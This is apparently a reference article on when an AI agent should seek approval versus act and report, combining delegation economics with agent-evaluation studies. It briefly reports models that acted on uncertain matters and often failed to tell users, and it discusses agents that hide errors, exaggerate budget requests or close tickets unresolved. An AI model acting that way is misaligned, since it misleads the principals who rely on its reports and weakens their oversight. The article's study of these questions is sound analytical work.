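# When an AI agent should act and report rather than ask first

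## The choice between asking first and reporting afterwards

An AI agent is a software system in which an AI model uses tools, such as an email account, a calendar or a command line, to carry out a task for a person or organisation, called its *principal*. Few instructions spell out every step. When the agent reaches a step that the principal didn't mention, it can *ask first*, which means waiting for approval, or *act and report*, which means taking the step and then telling the principal. Questions take up the principal's time, so an agent that asks about everything saves its principal very little, but if it never asks, it will sooner or later do something that nobody can undo. Economists have modelled the same choice in the relationship between managers and their subordinates, and software researchers have designed systems with it in mind since at least the 1990s.

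### Four arrangements for one task

Suppose the head of a small team tells an agent to tidy the team's shared calendar for next week. The agent finds two entries named "Budget review", one on Tuesday and one on Thursday, with almost the same guest list. It looks like somebody moved the meeting to Thursday and forgot to delete the Tuesday entry. Deleting it would send a cancellation to eight people.

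Under ask first, the agent proposes the deletion and waits. If the team head never answers, Tuesday's entry stays. The agent could instead give notice that it will delete the entry at five o'clock unless the team head objects, and go ahead if it hears nothing. Under act and report, it deletes the entry and immediately tells the team head, who can restore it if the guess was wrong. It could also delete the entry and say nothing, leaving the team head to find out by checking the calendar or by turning up to an empty room on Tuesday.

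Agents that ask first have run into trouble when the user doesn't answer. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software agents, each called Friday, that rescheduled meetings for a research group at the University of Southern California. In an early version, a Friday that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for the answer, while colleagues stood in the meeting room without any word. The developers then set a five-minute limit, so that a Friday asked first for five minutes and then acted alone. One Friday reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Scerri and colleagues' remedy was to let the agent gain time with a less disruptive step, such as postponing the meeting, and to plan such steps ahead. The planning was necessary because another early Friday had postponed a single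 meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

Two older scales already cover most of these arrangements. Sheridan and Verplank drew up ten levels of automation in 1978, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave the list its usual form in 2000. The computer offers no help at the first level, a full list of options at the second, a short list at the third and a single suggestion at the fourth. From the fifth level up it also acts. The other scale comes from management. *Who's Got the Monkey?* (Oncken and Wass, 1974) lists five degrees of initiative that a manager can take towards a boss, and the two lowest are to wait for instructions and to ask what to do.

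| Arrangement | If the principal stays silent | Level of automation (of 10) | Degree of initiative (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | The agent does not act | 5: acts if the person approves | 3: recommend, then take resulting action |
| Give notice, act unless stopped | The agent acts | 6: gives the person a limited time to veto | No equivalent |
| Act and report | The action stands | 7: acts, then always informs the person | 4: act, but advise at once; 5: act, then report routinely |
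| Act silently | The action stands | 8 to 10: informs the person on request, or at the computer's discretion, or disregards the person | No equivalent |

Even the highest degree of initiative on the managerial scale includes a report. Oncken and Wass wanted managers to forbid the two lowest degrees, because a subordinate who brings an open question also hands over the problem. Four subordinates who each hand over three problems a day leave their manager with 60 by the end of the working week. Oncken and Wass also wanted the manager and subordinate to agree on a degree of initiative for each problem rather than for the whole job. This is close to giving the subordinate a *permitted range*, the set of actions an agent may take without asking (economists call it a delegation set).

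*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats the level as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before every step. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to ranking automation on a single scale because it suggests that every gain in automation reduces the person's control. An agent can act alone without reducing that control if its actions are easy to undo. For example, if entries deleted from a team's calendar stay in a bin for a month, the agent can delete them without asking and the team head can still restore them.

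The bin only helps, though, if the team head hears of the deletion in time. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes this requirement in its standard for when an agent may act. Each claim the agent relies on must meet one of three conditions: the agent has seen that it is true, the user has settled it by answering a question, or the agent tells the user about it while the act can still be undone. Here the agent relies on the claim that Tuesday's meeting is a leftover, and a report on Wednesday would come too late to justify the deletion.

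Zhao and colleagues tested the last condition once, by giving 13 older models a tool to undo their changes. Models that had held back became more likely to act. But 12 models went ahead despite signs of a second matching record, and 11 of those told the user in at most half of the runs in which they acted. A principal who chooses to let an agent act and report may therefore not receive the report.

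### Permission, information and authority

A *permission question* seeks approval, and an agent can have reason to ask one even when it knows every relevant fact. An *information question* seeks a fact the agent lacks. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) separates the two in a set of test cases, most of them in pairs that differ in one feature. In one pair, the agent is about to make the same calendar edit after two different requests. The first is "Move Project Sync to 3 PM", and the second is "Review my calendar for conflicts tomorrow and tell me what you find." The agent knows just as much in the second case, but the user hasn't asked it to change anything. In another pair, the user wants generated files cleared out of a folder, and the agent either moves a thumbnail image to the Trash, where it can be restored for 30 days, or deletes it permanently. The agent has the facts it needs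 in both cases, but only the permanent deletion seems to call for a question.

An information question about the team calendar would be which of the two budget reviews is the live one. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies questions like this, which concern a preference, constraint or specification that the principal never stated. The agent can often find the answer itself in old records, or work on other parts of the task while it waits for a reply. Last week's emails might well show which review is live, but they will not settle whether the agent may delete an entry that a colleague made, unless they contain a standing rule on the matter.

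An answer to an information question also does not grant permission, at least on a strict view. *Authorization Closure Graph* (2026), a design for customer-service agents, treats a customer's reason for cancelling as a fact that does not authorise the cancellation. If the action needs approval, the system shows the customer the exact action and its consequences, and a confirmation covers that action once. This is stricter than most people are with an assistant. If the team head replied that Thursday's review was the real one, a human assistant would delete Tuesday's without asking again, and would nearly always be right. The strict view makes more sense where the action has consequences that the principal has not seen, such as the eight cancellation notices.

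An agent that mixes a request for permission with another question may need a second exchange. Pochampally answered the models' questions with a fixed yes and let them continue. The model went ahead in 117 of 120 cases after a simple permission question, 65% of the time after a question that offered an alternative, and only a third of the time after one about timing, since a yes doesn't make clear which of two options is meant.

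Asking does not guarantee that the principal decides, either. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) define *formal authority* as the right to decide and *real authority* as effective control over decisions. In their economic model, which the next section explains, a principal who knows little about the matter does best to rubber-stamp the subordinate's proposal, because choosing something else could turn out worse. If a team head uses a phone to approve forty deletions without opening the calendar, the team head keeps formal authority but the agent has real authority. The team head may keep more control by letting the agent act first, then reading each report and restoring whatever should have stayed.

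### When a question is worth its cost

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gave a rule for choosing between asking and acting. The rule guided LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut could do nothing, ask, or open the calendar with a draft appointment. The value of each option depends on whether the user wants the service, so its expected value changes linearly with the probability, and the best option changes at two thresholds. LookOut did nothing below the lower threshold, asked between the two, and acted above the upper one. A recent successor, *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), also weighs the net value of asking against the value of acting, and accounts for corrections the user may make after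 the agent acts.

The inequality below is this reference's own illustration. It belongs to the same family, and allows for a reviewer who makes mistakes and a report that repairs part of the damage. An action counts as wrong if the principal, knowing the facts, would not have wanted the agent to take it. This includes *overreach*, an action the principal did not authorise. All values are in the same unit, such as euros.

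| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | Chance that the action is wrong | 0.05 |
| $L$ | Loss if it is wrong and nobody repairs it | 1000 |
| $d$ | Catch rate: chance that the reviewer stops a wrong action | 0.8 |
| $s$ | Recovery share: part of the loss that a later report allows the principal to undo | 0.9 or 0 |
| $c$ | Attention cost of the question | 10 |
| $f$ | Chance that the reviewer refuses a right action | 0.02 |
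| $B$ | Benefit of a right action | 50 |

The attention cost $c$ combines the interruption, the time it takes to answer and the delay to the task. Wang and colleagues penalize each one separately, which matters when an agent can withdraw a question before anyone has spent time on it.

Suppose that a report follows every action, with or without prior approval, and that a refused action brings neither gain nor loss. The expected values of acting and of asking, and the difference between them, are then

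$$V_{\text{act}} = (1-q)B - q(1-s)L$$

$$V_{\text{ask}} = (1-q)(1-f)B - q(1-d)(1-s)L - c$$

$$V_{\text{ask}} - V_{\text{act}} = q\,d\,(1-s)L - (1-q)fB - c$$

When the agent acts at once, a right action brings $B$ and a wrong one costs whatever the report cannot repair. When it asks, some right actions fall to a mistaken refusal, only the wrong actions that slip past the reviewer do damage, and the principal pays $c$ either way. Asking first is therefore better when

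$$q\,d\,(1-s)L > c + (1-q)fB.$$

The left side is the loss that approval prevents. The right side is the price of approval, in attention and in good actions refused.

Using the numbers from the table, suppose the agent tidies the calendar on Monday morning. If it was wrong about Tuesday's review, the team head reads the report at lunch and restores the entry, though the eight guests are somewhat confused, so $s = 0.9$. Asking would prevent an expected loss of $0.05 \times 0.8 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 4$ but cause an expected loss of $10 + 0.95 \times 0.02 \times 50 = 10.95$, so the agent should act and report. Now suppose the agent gets to the calendar ten minutes before the meeting on Tuesday, and the guests have gone elsewhere by the time the team head sees the report. Then $s = 0$, and asking would prevent an expected loss of 40 while still causing one of 10.95, so the agent should ask.

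The agent is equally likely to be wrong on both days, and the team head is equally likely to notice. The better choice switches at a recovery share of about 0.73. On Monday even a reviewer who caught every error would prevent a loss of only 5, so no improvement in reviewing could make asking worthwhile. On Tuesday asking is worthwhile once the reviewer catches 22% of errors. Solving the inequality for $q$, the agent's chance of being wrong, shows that the agent should ask on Monday if $q$ is above roughly 14%, and on Tuesday if it is above 1.4%.

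Whether a check is worth doing also depends on who does the checking. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, notes that commercial agents tend to rely on AI guardrails as the sole alternative to constant permission requests. One such guardrail is an *automated reviewer*, a separate model that allows or blocks an action in a person's place, which brings $c$ close to zero. If it caught and refused exactly as the team head does, which is doubtful, checking Monday's deletion would prevent a loss of 4 while adding one of 0.95, so the check would be worth doing.

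All of these quantities can vary, and the rest of the reference examines them. Three sections concern the chance of error $q$. An agent may not know the facts ("What the agent knows and who should decide"). It may know them but prefer a different outcome from the principal, in which case the distance between their aims also affects the size of $L$ ("How much disagreement delegation can bear"). Or it may not know what the principal prefers ("The agent's uncertainty about what the principal wants"). In that last case, the answers to information questions can replace a wrong action with a right one. If every error caught turned into a right action, the left side would gain another $q\,d\,B$, which is 2 in the example and not enough to change Monday's result.

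"The cost of a question and what approval catches" looks for measured values of $c$, $d$ and $f$. These are probably not independent, since a person with more questions to answer may read each one less closely. "What a report can still repair" examines $s$. The inequality also assumes that the report is honest, and "Doubt about the agent's alignment" drops that assumption. An agent with aims of its own may err more often and also hide its errors, which would raise $q$ and lower $s$.

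Somebody also has to estimate these numbers or replace them with rules. "Written rules and the judgment of current models" covers how well models do either, "What deployed agents and their users do" presents evidence from actual use, and "Where the boundary should lie" recombines the terms.

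## What the agent knows and who should decide

An agent can pick the wrong action because it doesn't know the facts, but a principal who insists on deciding may know even less. Aghion and Tirole model this problem with an employer and an employee who each try to find out which course of action is best. Who has the right to decide affects how hard each of them tries.

### Projects, effort and congruence

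Suppose the team head needs a venue for a two-day workshop. There are many venues, some so bad that cancelling would be better, and they all seem alike until somebody investigates them. Aghion and Tirole call such options projects. The principal's favourite project brings the principal a profit $B$, and the agent's favourite brings the agent a private benefit $b$, which for a human assistant might be a short journey home. (In the previous section's inequality, $B$ was the benefit of a right action, which is nearly the same thing.) The principal gets $\alpha B$ from the agent's favourite, and the agent gets $\beta b$ from the principal's.

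The numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, both above 0 and at most 1, measure *congruence*. The first, $\alpha$, is how far the agent's preferred choice also serves the principal. If $\alpha$ is 0.7, the agent's favourite venue could always be worth 70% as much to the principal as the best one, or it could be the best one seven times in ten and worth nothing otherwise.

The principal learns what every venue is worth with probability $E$, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does so with probability $e$. Each party chooses its own probability and pays for it in effort, at costs $g_P(E)$ and $g_A(e)$ that climb ever more steeply. The agent's wage is fixed, so money gives the agent no reason to prefer the principal's favourite. Events then run in this order:

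1. The principal keeps formal authority or hands it to the agent.
2. Both parties investigate, privately and at the same time.
3. The party without authority tells the other as much as it likes of what it found.
4. The party with authority picks a project, or none.

A principal who has authority and knows the values picks the best venue, whatever the agent proposed. If the principal has authority but doesn't know the values, choosing blindly loses money on average because some venues are so bad, choosing nothing brings zero, and approving the agent's proposal brings $\alpha B$ on average. The principal therefore approves the proposal, even with no way to check the agent's word. The agent has real authority with probability $(1-E)e$, the chance that the agent knows the values and the principal doesn't, but the principal always keeps the formal right to decide.

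This rubber-stamping is rational only if the agent's favourite is worth more to the principal, on average, than doing nothing. Suppose seven proposals in ten are worth 100 and the other three each cause the same loss. Approving blindly is better on average than doing nothing if that loss is below about 233. If the loss is larger, an uninformed principal should refuse. Aghion and Tirole note that in such cases the principal can also withhold approval until the agent produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project.

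An approval step can also give the principal a chance to become informed before answering. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) treats approval as substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks and actually override the recommendation. Without these conditions, $E$ is close to zero whatever the person's title. Even a diligent principal may see only the options the system selected. Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that a system can gain real authority this way while managers keep the sign-off. Some of that authority may belong to the company that trained the model, because in Park's experiments alignment training made a model much less able to change its recommendation when circumstances justified a change.

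### The price of giving up the right

If the principal keeps formal authority, the principal's expected payoff is

$$u_P = EB + (1-E)\,e\,\alpha B - g_P(E),$$

and if the agent has it,

$$u_P^{d} = e\,\alpha B + (1-e)\,EB - g_P(E).$$

The agent's payoffs have the same form. They are $E\beta b + (1-E)eb - g_A(e)$ when the principal has authority and $eb + (1-e)E\beta b - g_A(e)$ when the agent has it.

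Take $B = 100$, $\alpha = 0.7$, $e = 0.9$ and $E = 0.3$, so that the agent usually knows which venue is which and the principal usually doesn't. There are four possible cases.

| Who knows the values | Probability | Principal's profit if the principal has authority | Principal's profit if the agent has authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.27 | 100 | 70 |
| Only the agent | 0.63 | 70 | 70 |
| Only the principal | 0.03 | 100 | 100 |
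| Neither | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |
| **Expected profit before effort costs** | | **74.1** | **66** |

The right to decide makes a difference only when both parties know the values. If just one of them does, the other goes along. The gap of 8.1 is therefore the chance that both know, multiplied by what the principal loses when the agent's favourite replaces the best project:

$$e \cdot E \cdot (1-\alpha) \cdot B = 0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 8.1.$$

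A principal who rarely investigates gives up very little by delegating. With $E = 0.05$, the gap falls to 1.35. But a principal who knows the subject well should keep the decision. Once $E$ exceeds $\alpha$, an informed agent with authority does more harm than an ignorant one, because it chooses its own favourite over a better project that the principal would probably have found.

### Initiative, overload and urgency

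So far the example has held effort fixed, and at fixed effort the principal always does at least as well by keeping the right. Aghion and Tirole's case for giving it up depends on effort changing. Each party raises its probability of being informed until the marginal cost equals the marginal gain. If the principal has authority, this gives

$$(1-\alpha e)B = g_P'(E), \qquad (1-E)b = g_A'(e),$$

and if the agent has authority,

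$$(1-e)B = g_P'(E), \qquad (1-\beta E)b = g_A'(e).$$

An employee who needs approval gains nothing from investigating when the principal also knows what to do, because the principal then ignores the proposal. An employee with authority can always act on the findings. At $E = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.7$, authority raises the employee's marginal gain from effort from $0.70b$ to $0.79b$. The principal's gain from investigating falls from 37 to 10, so the principal investigates less, which further encourages the employee to investigate. Aghion and Tirole call the employee's increased effort "initiative."

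Initiative can't make delegation better than approval in the example, because the agent already knows the values nine times in ten. If $E$ stays at 0.3, even a perfectly informed agent would bring the principal only 70, which is still below 74.1. Initiative can add more when the agent is often ignorant. An agent who knows the values half the time under approval brings the principal 54.5, and delegation would do better if having authority raised that share to just over 61%.

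Giving the agent authority also changes its incentive to share knowledge. A subordinate who makes the principal better informed gets $\beta b$ more often but loses real authority, and so gains only if $\beta$ exceeds $e$. An agent with authority doesn't risk this loss, because the principal can no longer use the information to overrule it.

In Aghion and Tirole's model of overload, a manager divides limited attention among several subordinates. Adding subordinates reduces the manager's control over each task but gives each subordinate more reason to work. They show that a firm should always hire beyond the point where another subordinate would stop adding profit if nobody changed their behaviour. A manager with time to spare can't credibly promise not to interfere, but an overloaded manager has too little time to interfere much, so no promise is needed. In the example, suppose the team head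 has enough attention for ten tasks at $E = 0.3$ and spreads it over thirty at $E = 0.1$. If the agents' knowledge stays the same, the expected profit per task falls from 74.1 to 66.7, and the share of tasks in which the agent has real authority rises from 63% to 81%.

Urgency has a similar effect. Suppose the principal begins to investigate when the proposal arrives, and the project earns nothing until the principal approves it. Waiting a little longer costs $\alpha B$ for each unit of time, while an answer would improve the project by $(1-\alpha)B$ for the rest of its useful life. If discounting is negligible, the principal should approve without checking when

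$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \geq hT,$$

where $T$ is the project's useful life and $h$ is the rate at which checking initially turns up the answer. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and an answer every hour on average, the principal should approve anything with a useful life below 2 hours and 20 minutes unread. Aghion and Tirole add that an agent with a self-serving project might submit it late to escape scrutiny, so a late proposal may deserve a closer look.

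Full delegation in this model is irrevocable, so it is more drastic than act and report. Aghion and Tirole also sketch *contingent delegation*, in which the agent needs no prior approval but the principal can stop the project afterwards at a cost. Suppose the best project is worth either 40 or 160 to the principal, with equal probability, and reversing the agent's choice costs 60. Suppose also that the two disagree in three cases in ten, and that the agent's favourite is then worthless to the principal. The principal will reverse the choice only when 160 is at stake. At the same levels of knowledge as before, the expected profit is 70.05, compared with 66 under full delegation and 74.1 when the agent asks first. The agent should therefore act and report if a question costs the principal more than 4.05 per task.

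### Whether an AI agent has initiative to lose

Some of this transfers easily to AI agents. An agent that has read forty venue websites knows more than a team head who has read none, and the team head will tend to approve its choice. Congruence also applies, even if the agent has no interests of its own. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) assumes such an agent and still finds two reasons for its choices to differ from the principal's. Nobody can specify the objective completely, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent may also act on information that the principal would have rejected, such as a vendor's own web page. A team head who asks for a cheap venue could end up with one that a colleague in a wheelchair can't enter. In that case, $\alpha$ would be below 1 even though the agent has no private benefit $b$.

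The initiative effect is harder to apply to AI agents because it depends on $b$. Human employees work harder when they expect to get their way. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) models the AI system as an executor that has no utility of its own and does not choose its effort strategically. On that view, $e$ depends on the model, its tools and the time its developer allows it, and stays the same whether or not the agent needs approval.

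*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes the opposite view, arguing that agents hold information in internal representations that a principal can't reliably read, and that designers can use incentive schemes to motivate costly actions. The first point supports the idea that it matters who knows what, but it doesn't establish that an agent with more authority will search harder. A direct test would give the same agent the same task with and without the right to act, and compare how much it looks up. Any difference could have causes other than motivation. A developer who expects a person to check the result may allow the agent less time to search, and an agent that stops to ask can't learn from what would have happened if it had continued.

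If the agent's effort $e$ really is fixed, giving the agent the right to decide can never help the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model. The principal could keep that right, investigate just as little, approve whatever the agent proposes, and do at least as well. The case for overloading the team head weakens in the same way. If overload doesn't lead agents to take more initiative, the team head should stop adding agents once another one would contribute less than is lost by taking attention from the rest.

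But the model counts only the principal's effort to investigate a proposal, not the attention needed to receive and approve one. In the example, an agent that acts without a check brings $0.9 \times 70 = 63$. If the principal would have approved blindly, asking brings the same 63 minus the value of the attention it takes, so asking is worse. If the principal would have investigated with $E = 0.3$, asking brings 74.1 minus the burden of the investigation and the interruption, so asking is better when the two together are less than 11.1. With an AI agent, then, the attention saved has to justify delegation, and it does so most clearly for decisions that the principal wasn't going to examine.

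### When a better AI weakens the person

Someone other than the principal may check the agent's work. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) considers a firm that has both an employee and an AI. The AI investigates in the principal's place. It learns the projects' values with probability $E$, without effort, and then recommends the principal's favourite. The employee still has to work to learn them, and still prefers a different project. The firm can give the final decision to either the employee or the AI.

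If the AI has authority, the employee's findings matter only when the AI doesn't know the answer, so the employee's marginal gain from effort is $(1-E)b$. If the employee has authority, the gain is $(1-\beta E)b$, which is higher unless $\beta$ is 1. A more capable AI makes the employee less willing to work in either case, a danger Athey and colleagues describe as falling "asleep at the wheel". Even an employee with authority works less when the AI offers an acceptable fallback.

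The damage can outweigh the AI's contribution. In one version of the model, an employee without an AI always finds the answer, and an employee under an AI's authority finds it with probability $1-E$. The firm's expected profit with the AI in charge is then

$$EB + (1-E)^2\alpha B.$$

With $B = 100$ and $\alpha = 0.7$, the firm earns 70 without any AI. If it gives authority to an AI that knows the answer 29% of the time, its profit falls to about 64. Profit doesn't return to 70 until the AI knows the answer 57% of the time. The firm might therefore choose a less capable AI than it could have, or none at all. Athey and colleagues also describe an "antagonistic AI", biased towards options the employee dislikes so that the employee works harder to find an alternative. Once $E$ reaches $\alpha$, the AI should always have authority, however the employee responds.

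These numbers depend heavily on how strongly effort responds. The model also assumes the firm can't observe or reward the employee's diligence, whereas a real employer could at least spot-check it. On the other hand, the AI in the basic model recommends nothing when it doesn't know the answer. An AI that confidently recommended a bad venue would do more damage to a firm whose employee had stopped looking.

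A principal who checks the AI's work also does less as the AI improves. In Aghion and Tirole's equations, the marginal gain from the principal's attention falls from 65 when the agent knows the values half the time to 37 when it knows them nine times in ten. But this principal receives both the profit and the saving in effort, so a better-informed agent can't leave the principal worse off. The problem in Athey and colleagues' firm arises because the employee benefits from working less while the firm bears the loss.

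Decisions can still get worse. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, study a person who receives AI advice, chooses how much more to find out, and then acts. They measure the quality of the final decision, not the person's effort. Advice never lowers expected quality if the world can be in only two states, such as "the venue is free" and "it isn't", but it can if there are three. In their example, a doctor must decide whether to treat a patient. Treatment is worth 1 if the patient is at low risk, 3 if the illness is severe, and −3 if the patient has a condition that makes the treatment harmful. Without advice, the doctor orders tests. Advice can make the doctor sure enough to skip them, even though they would have improved the decision more than the advice did.

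This matters for approval because a proposal is also advice. A team head who is asked "Book the Harbour Hotel?" may look into fewer venues than one who starts without a suggestion, and the colleagues who attend the workshop have no say in that choice to search less.

### Authority kept at a loss

Principals may not behave as these models suggest. *Incomplete Contracts and the Internal Organization of Firms*, a survey by Aghion, Bloom and Van Reenen (2013), reports that firms delegate more where preferences agree, as measured by trust. That fits the theory but doesn't show whether they delegate enough. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) tested this in *The Lure of Authority*, using a laboratory version of Aghion and Tirole's game.

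A total of 504 people, mostly students in Zurich, took part in the main experiment and its variations. They played ten rounds in pairs of one principal and one agent, with changing partners. Each pair faced 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the face-down cards, one was the principal's favourite, one was the agent's, and 33 paid nothing. A player's own favourite paid that player 40 points and the other player 20 or 35, depending on the treatment. The principal first decided whether to keep the right to choose a card that round or give it to the agent. Both players then chose a probability of seeing all the cards. Certainty cost 25 points, and a 50% chance cost 6.25. The player without the right to choose could recommend one card.

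The model predicts that principals should always delegate when the agent's favourite pays them 35 and never when it pays them 20.

| Principal's points from the agent's favourite | Agent's points from the principal's favourite | Predicted delegation | Actual delegation | Principal's average points after keeping authority | Principal's average points after delegating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 0% | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
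| 20 | 20 | 0% | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | 100% | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | 100% | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

Principals rubber-stamped recommendations almost exactly as the theory predicts. Uninformed principals who had kept authority followed the agent's recommendation 94.1% of the time, and informed ones always chose their own favourite option. But most principals kept authority even when delegating should have earned them more. Those who did delegate earned 30.4% more in one treatment and 44.5% more in the other.

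Principals who delegate might differ from those who don't, so these percentages may not show what principals who kept authority would have gained by delegating. Fehr and colleagues therefore asked principals how much effort they expected from the agent under each arrangement. Based on those expectations, delegating would have raised principals' earnings in 68% of the cases where they kept authority in the first treatment, and in 92% in the second. Inexperience doesn't explain much of the reluctance to delegate. In a version with 50 rounds and a larger reward for delegating, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time in the second half.

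Fehr and colleagues' explanation is that people dislike being overruled, probably because they regret having given away the right to decide. After delegating, principals who had found the best card and watched the agent pick another were less likely to delegate in the next round than principals who had never found it, although both earned the same from the agent's card. The researchers also ran a version in which the player without authority could neither investigate nor recommend, so nobody could be overruled. Principals delegated 67.1% of the time in that version, compared with 41.3% in one that allowed overruling and offered a similar predicted gain.

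The size of the loss probably doesn't carry over to AI agents. In the two treatments where delegation should have raised earnings, the model predicted gains of only 3% and 10%. The actual difference was much larger, mainly because principals who kept authority earned four to five points less than predicted. They worked too hard, and their agents chose zero effort in 28.5% to 50.3% of cases, depending on the treatment, even though the smallest positive effort cost only 0.06 points. An AI agent that searches just as thoroughly when it needs approval would spare the principal much of that loss. But a human principal might still dislike being overruled.

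A more recent experiment found a similar preference with AI. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. Each person played three games, one with an AI that recommended moves, one with an AI that commented on the person's own moves, and one with an AI that could make moves alone. The adviser was preferred by 44% of people and the AI that acted alone by 19%, yet the groups' total earnings rose significantly only when the AI that could act alone was available. The AI's proposals created more value than people's own, but people who had to approve them often changed or ignored them. This is weaker evidence that people will give up money to keep control than Fehr and colleagues' result, because much of the benefit went to other players and the evidence that the person who delegated gained was only suggestive.

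People may want to hand over the work but keep the right to decide. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) surveyed 289 people in the United States, whose written answers favoured an AI that does much of a task while a person keeps oversight, approval or the final decision. If the decision can still be changed when the report arrives, an agent that acts and reports leaves people with oversight and the final decision, but not prior approval.

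## How much disagreement delegation can bear

The rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model makes more sense when the agent is choosing among unfamiliar venues than when it is requesting a sum of money. A team head who thinks the agent overspends can approve a little less than it asked for, and an agent that expects the cut has a reason to ask for more.

Suppose the agent has to set the workshop's budget. To the team head, the right amount is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €10,000. The agent has worked out the right amount from the registrations and last year's invoices, but left to itself, it would spend €1,000 more, perhaps because its developer trained it on guests' ratings. Park found that alignment training changed how much weight a model gave to different stakeholders, and could reverse their ranking.

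Economists put this problem on a scale from 0 to 1. The right amount to spend is the state $\theta$, which is the principal's ideal. The agent's ideal is $\theta + \delta$, where the *bias* $\delta$ is the fixed distance between the two ideals, here 0.1. Bias replaces congruence, the measure used for separate projects. If the team spends $y$, the principal loses $(y-\theta)^2$ and the agent loses $(y-\theta-\delta)^2$, so for each of them, missing its ideal by €2,000 is four times as bad as missing it by €1,000.

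### What an unverifiable answer is worth

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such an agent can tell the principal through cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and that the principal can't check. The agent can't credibly report an exact figure, because it would add €1,000 if the team head took the figure at face value and €2,000 if the team head subtracted €1,000. When each side responds as well as it can to the other, the agent reports only which of several intervals contains the right amount, and the team head spends the midpoint of that interval.

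At the boundary between two intervals, the agent must be indifferent between the two midpoints, since otherwise it would misreport amounts close to the boundary. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a course at MIT, shows that this condition reduces to

$$\theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n-\theta_{n-1}) + 4\delta,$$

where the $\theta_n$ are the boundaries. Each interval is longer than the one below it by $4\delta$. With $N$ intervals, these extra lengths add up to $2N(N-1)\delta$, so $N$ intervals fit between 0 and 1 only if that sum is below 1.

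With $\delta = 0.1$, the extra lengths come to 0.4 for two intervals and 1.2 for three, so the agent has only two distinguishable messages. If the message means "up to €3,000", the team head spends €1,500, and if it means "more than €3,000", the team head spends €6,500. The cutoff is €3,000 because an agent that knows €3,000 to be right would like to spend €4,000, which is halfway between €1,500 and €6,500. If the agent asks "May I spend €6,730?", the team head can conclude only that the right amount is above €3,000.

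The expected loss from asking is

$$\frac{1}{12N^2} + \frac{\delta^2(N^2-1)}{3}.$$

The first term is the loss from $N$ equal intervals, and the second is the additional loss because the actual intervals are unequal. At $\delta = 0.1$ the total loss is 0.031, or a typical error of about €1,760. A team head who ignored the agent and always spent €5,000 would have a loss of 1/12, about 0.083, or a typical error of about €2,890.

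Exaggerating doesn't help the agent either. Its expected loss is the team head's plus $\delta^2$, or 0.041, and it would lose only 0.010 if it could commit to telling the truth. But in each particular case, if the team head believed its report, the agent would gain by exaggerating.

Two messages are also the most the team head can hope for. Communication always has another equilibrium, in which the agent's messages mean nothing and the team head ignores them. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) counts the risk of ending up in that equilibrium as a drawback of communication compared with delegation, which has only one equilibrium.

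The problem disappears when the possible right answers are far enough apart compared with the agent's bias. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the state can only be 0, 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4. An agent with a bias of 3/16 would still report the state as one step higher than it is, because the resulting decision is closer to what it wants. An agent with a bias below 1/8 would tell the truth, because the decision one step up would be further from what it wants. Similarly, if caterers sell packages €2,500 apart and one of them is always exactly right, an agent that would like to spend €1,000 more than the team head still wants the same package, so it doesn't need to ask.

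A biased agent can also be credible when it compares options. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who wants the customer to buy one of them and doesn't care which. The customer would learn nothing from praise for both, but the seller can honestly say which is better. In the example, this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and also leaves the customer better off. Similarly, an agent that always wants to spend more may still say honestly which of two equally expensive caterers is better.

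### Why handing over the decision does better

*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares this sort of communication with letting the agent decide. An agent that decides alone uses everything it knows but spends €1,000 too much every time. The team head's expected loss is then $\delta^2$, or 0.010, about a third of the loss from asking.

In this example, delegation does better than asking whenever the agent's messages carry any information. Informative messages need at least two intervals, and with $N \geq 2$ the fraction $(N^2-1)/3$ is at least 1. The second term in the loss from asking is therefore at least $\delta^2$, the loss from delegating, and the first term adds to it.

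When the bias is small, the principal loses far more by asking than by delegating, because the loss from asking is close to $\delta/3$ and the loss from delegating is $\delta^2$. At a bias of €100, asking loses 0.0033 and delegating loses 0.0001. The ratio between the two losses grows as the agent's aims get closer to the principal's.

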